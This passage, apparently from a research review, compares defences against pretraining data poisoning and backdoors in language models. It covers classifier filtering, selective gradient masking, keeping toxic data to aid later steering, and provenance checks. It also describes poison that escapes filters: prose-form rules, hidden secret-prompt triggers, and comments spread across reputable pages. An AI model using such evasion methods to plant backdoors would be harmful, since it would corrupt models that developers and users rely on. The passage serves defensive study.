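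The claim that filtering becomes more effective with scale is about filtered models relative to unfiltered ones of the same size. In Rathi and Radford's fitted trends, filtered models still improve on medical text as they grow, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning on medical text, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered models.

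When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate for a poor classifier by making it much stricter, so that it removed nearly all the medical text and much of the other text. Larger models learned other subjects well enough from what remained, although stricter filters made models of every size somewhat worse. The largest model tested had 521 million parameters.

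### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues tried to make missed examples less harmful. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In one experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in each layer's feed-forward part. The training program treats three kinds of example differently:

- On examples flagged as belonging to the subject, it sets the gradients for all other parameters to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
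- On examples that are confidently clean, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- On everything else, it trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what training stored in them. The method can work on unflagged examples because those parameters already handle the subject, so most of what the model learns from such examples tends to be stored there too. Shilov and colleagues found that unflagged examples of the subject produced much larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than other text did.

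They tested this by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on simple stories in English and Spanish. With ordinary filtering, the model learned a noticeable amount of Spanish even when the filter missed only a small part of it. To compare the methods, they defined leakage as the amount of Spanish text that would teach an ordinary model as much as the masked model retained, divided by the amount that went unflagged. Ordinary filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. In one run with masking, 144 million unflagged tokens had the same effect as 965,000 would have on an ordinary model, a leakage of about 0.007.

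Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unflagged. The reserved part stayed the same size while the network and its training data grew, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size. In a more realistic test, a model of 254 million parameters lost more of its biology knowledge than filtered models with the same general ability. This took about 5–6% more computation.

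If poison leaked at a rate of 0.02, 5,000 surviving documents would have the effect of only 100. But Spanish made up about 60% of the stories, so selective gradient masking had plenty of flagged examples. A developer who has found none of an attacker's documents has nothing to flag, so the reserved part of the model would not learn to absorb them. The method looks more useful against a known subject or a poisoning campaign that the developer has partly discovered.

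### Whether filtering results contradict the interference theory

These trends seem to conflict with the theory of Huang and colleagues. If wider networks retain rare material better, a large model should learn more than a small one from the medical tokens that a filter misses, and filtering should gradually stop working as models grow.

They may not conflict, because a broad subject contains many features while a backdoor may need only one. Suppose a filter removes 99% of all medical examples. In the toy theory, this cuts the utility of every medical feature a hundredfold. If those utilities fall as $1/i^2$, a network of any width then learns about a tenth as many medical features as it would from unfiltered data, though a wide network still learns more of them than a narrow one. Filtering a backdoor's examples at the same rate weakens its single feature, but a wide enough network can still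 learn it.

This calculation predicts that the handicap, measured as a ratio of widths, stays the same as networks grow, but Rathi and Radford measured a growing handicap. It could grow if their classifier recognises technical medical text more reliably than everyday remarks about health, because technical detail is what larger models would otherwise have learned. They did not test this explanation.

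Better retention of rare material may instead be too weak to matter much at these sizes, which would be less favourable to the theory. If the effect were strong, the handicap should have shrunk between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through the filter. The toy theory also allows for a reversal, because a subject has a limited number of features. A network wide enough to hold even the weakened features would, with enough training, catch up with one trained on unfiltered data.

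The leakage results fit the theory more easily. If larger networks store different kinds of material in more separate parameters, unflagged Spanish should interfere less with the parameters for English, and deleting the reserved part should remove more of the Spanish.

Filtering studies and poisoning studies therefore measure different things, and the factor of 7,000 is not evidence that filters stop backdoors. Shilov and colleagues contrast the falling leakage in their results with the constant poison count in Souly and colleagues' results. They take this constant count to imply that larger models need increasingly accurate classifiers. As the recall table shows, that follows only if the amount of poison grows with the corpus. A direct test would leave the same number of harmless "brindlewick" pages in filtered corpora for several model sizes and measure how often each model switches to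 German.

### The case for keeping some bad data

Removing every bad example may make bad behavior harder to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that training on toxic text can give a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress more precisely.

Their argument starts with the entanglement of a feature. If $v_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ inside the model, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature:

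$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A model with more features than dimensions cannot keep all of them at right angles. In a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, Li and colleagues made some features rarer than others. The rare features overlapped more with other features, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. By analogy, if a model has seen little toxic text, suppressing toxicity also disturbs unrelated features.

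They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity along a chosen direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
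|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic than the clean model after every treatment. Strong steering harmed its ability to predict ordinary text more than it harmed the clean model's, but it was still less toxic when the damage was similar. It had a toxicity score of 8.2 with medium steering, compared with 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was toxic, and the benefit shrank above that share.

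This is decent evidence about toxicity, but there are several reasons not to extend it to backdoors. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests, and precise knowledge. A model can learn to be rude from all sorts of text, so removing the worst examples doesn't remove the ability. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and filtering those out can prevent the model from learning it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results for both tendencies and knowledge. A trigger rule is precise knowledge, because only the poisoned documents teach that "brindlewick" calls for German.

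Rathi and Radford's refusal tests support the same conclusion. After token removal, a model trained to refuse medical questions refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training, and it still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic in context. Relying on familiarity also means that the model cannot easily tell one missing subject from another. Document filtering did much worse, producing a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

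We can't infer the effect of a few hundred documents in a web corpus from an experiment in which 10% of the data is toxic. The benefit also depends on developers applying the steering later and on nobody removing it. If they release the model's parameters, anyone can switch the steering off and get the more toxic model.

Li and colleagues tested only one model size. Their geometric argument suggests that larger models may benefit less from extra toxic text. With 12 features in 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more, but in 8 dimensions this bound falls to 0.21. A wider model might therefore separate toxicity from other features after seeing fewer examples. If a developer keeps bad data for this purpose, it should be identified and labelled. Undetected poison offers no comparable benefit, because nobody knows which behaviour to train against.

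### What filters miss

A filter can catch poison because the content is recognisably bad or because the text looks unusual. Hu and colleagues stated their rules in ordinary prose, which makes the second approach harder because the documents lack the chat formatting that a filter could look for in planted conversations. A careful reader could still notice the claims in these documents, but finding them automatically requires a classifier that can recognise their claims in text about almost any technical topic.

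Other poison teaches a behaviour without showing it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made models learn a secret answer to a secret prompt, using poison that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They did this to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained a model on their data. Neither the prompt nor the answer appeared in the training text, so searching the data for the unwanted answer would find nothing.

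Larger models learned the secrets better. In one set of runs, 20% of the answer's tokens were among the model's 20 most likely guesses at 135 million parameters, 80% at 360 million and 100% at 1.4 billion. Fine-tuning on another billion tokens of clean text did not change these figures. The largest model's result may not be due to size alone, because it trained on twice as much text as the others and so saw twice as much poison. Bouaziz and colleagues found that the amount of poison mattered more than its share of the training data. The two smaller models trained on equal amounts of text, so comparing them gives better evidence of the effect of size.

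Although this poison hides its purpose, Bouaziz and colleagues found that a quality classifier or a perplexity filter could remove it. They had not tried to make the text look natural. Poison that hides its purpose and also reads well would be much harder to catch. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that beat even unrealistically strong defences applied to the dataset.

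Training a model on a suspicious batch of data alone is not a reliable test either, because Clarke and colleagues found that poison with no effect by itself can work when combined with clean data.

Checking each document's provenance (where it came from and who could have changed it) avoids some of these problems because the developer doesn't have to recognise the poison. A developer could verify that downloaded files match their original fingerprints, prefer versions of a page that have been unchanged for some time, and limit how many documents any one source contributes. With a limit of 10 documents per source, an attacker would need at least 25 sources to place 250 documents, however innocent the text looked.

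Provenance checks also make filtering easier by reducing the number of poisoned documents that reach the filter. If they cut 10,000 planted documents to 1,000, the recall needed to let through fewer than 250 falls from just over 97.5% to just over 75%. The checks also help after a poisoned document is found, because investigators can use its source to trace others.

Such records are hard to keep because, as Bouaziz and colleagues point out, training sets combine many sources and are repeatedly filtered and updated. Knowing the website is also not enough when strangers can write on it. The comments that Graf and colleagues studied would appear on thousands of unrelated and often reputable pages, so a limit per website would barely affect them. To catch that kind of poison, a developer would have to separate comments from the rest of each page and treat them as a separate source.
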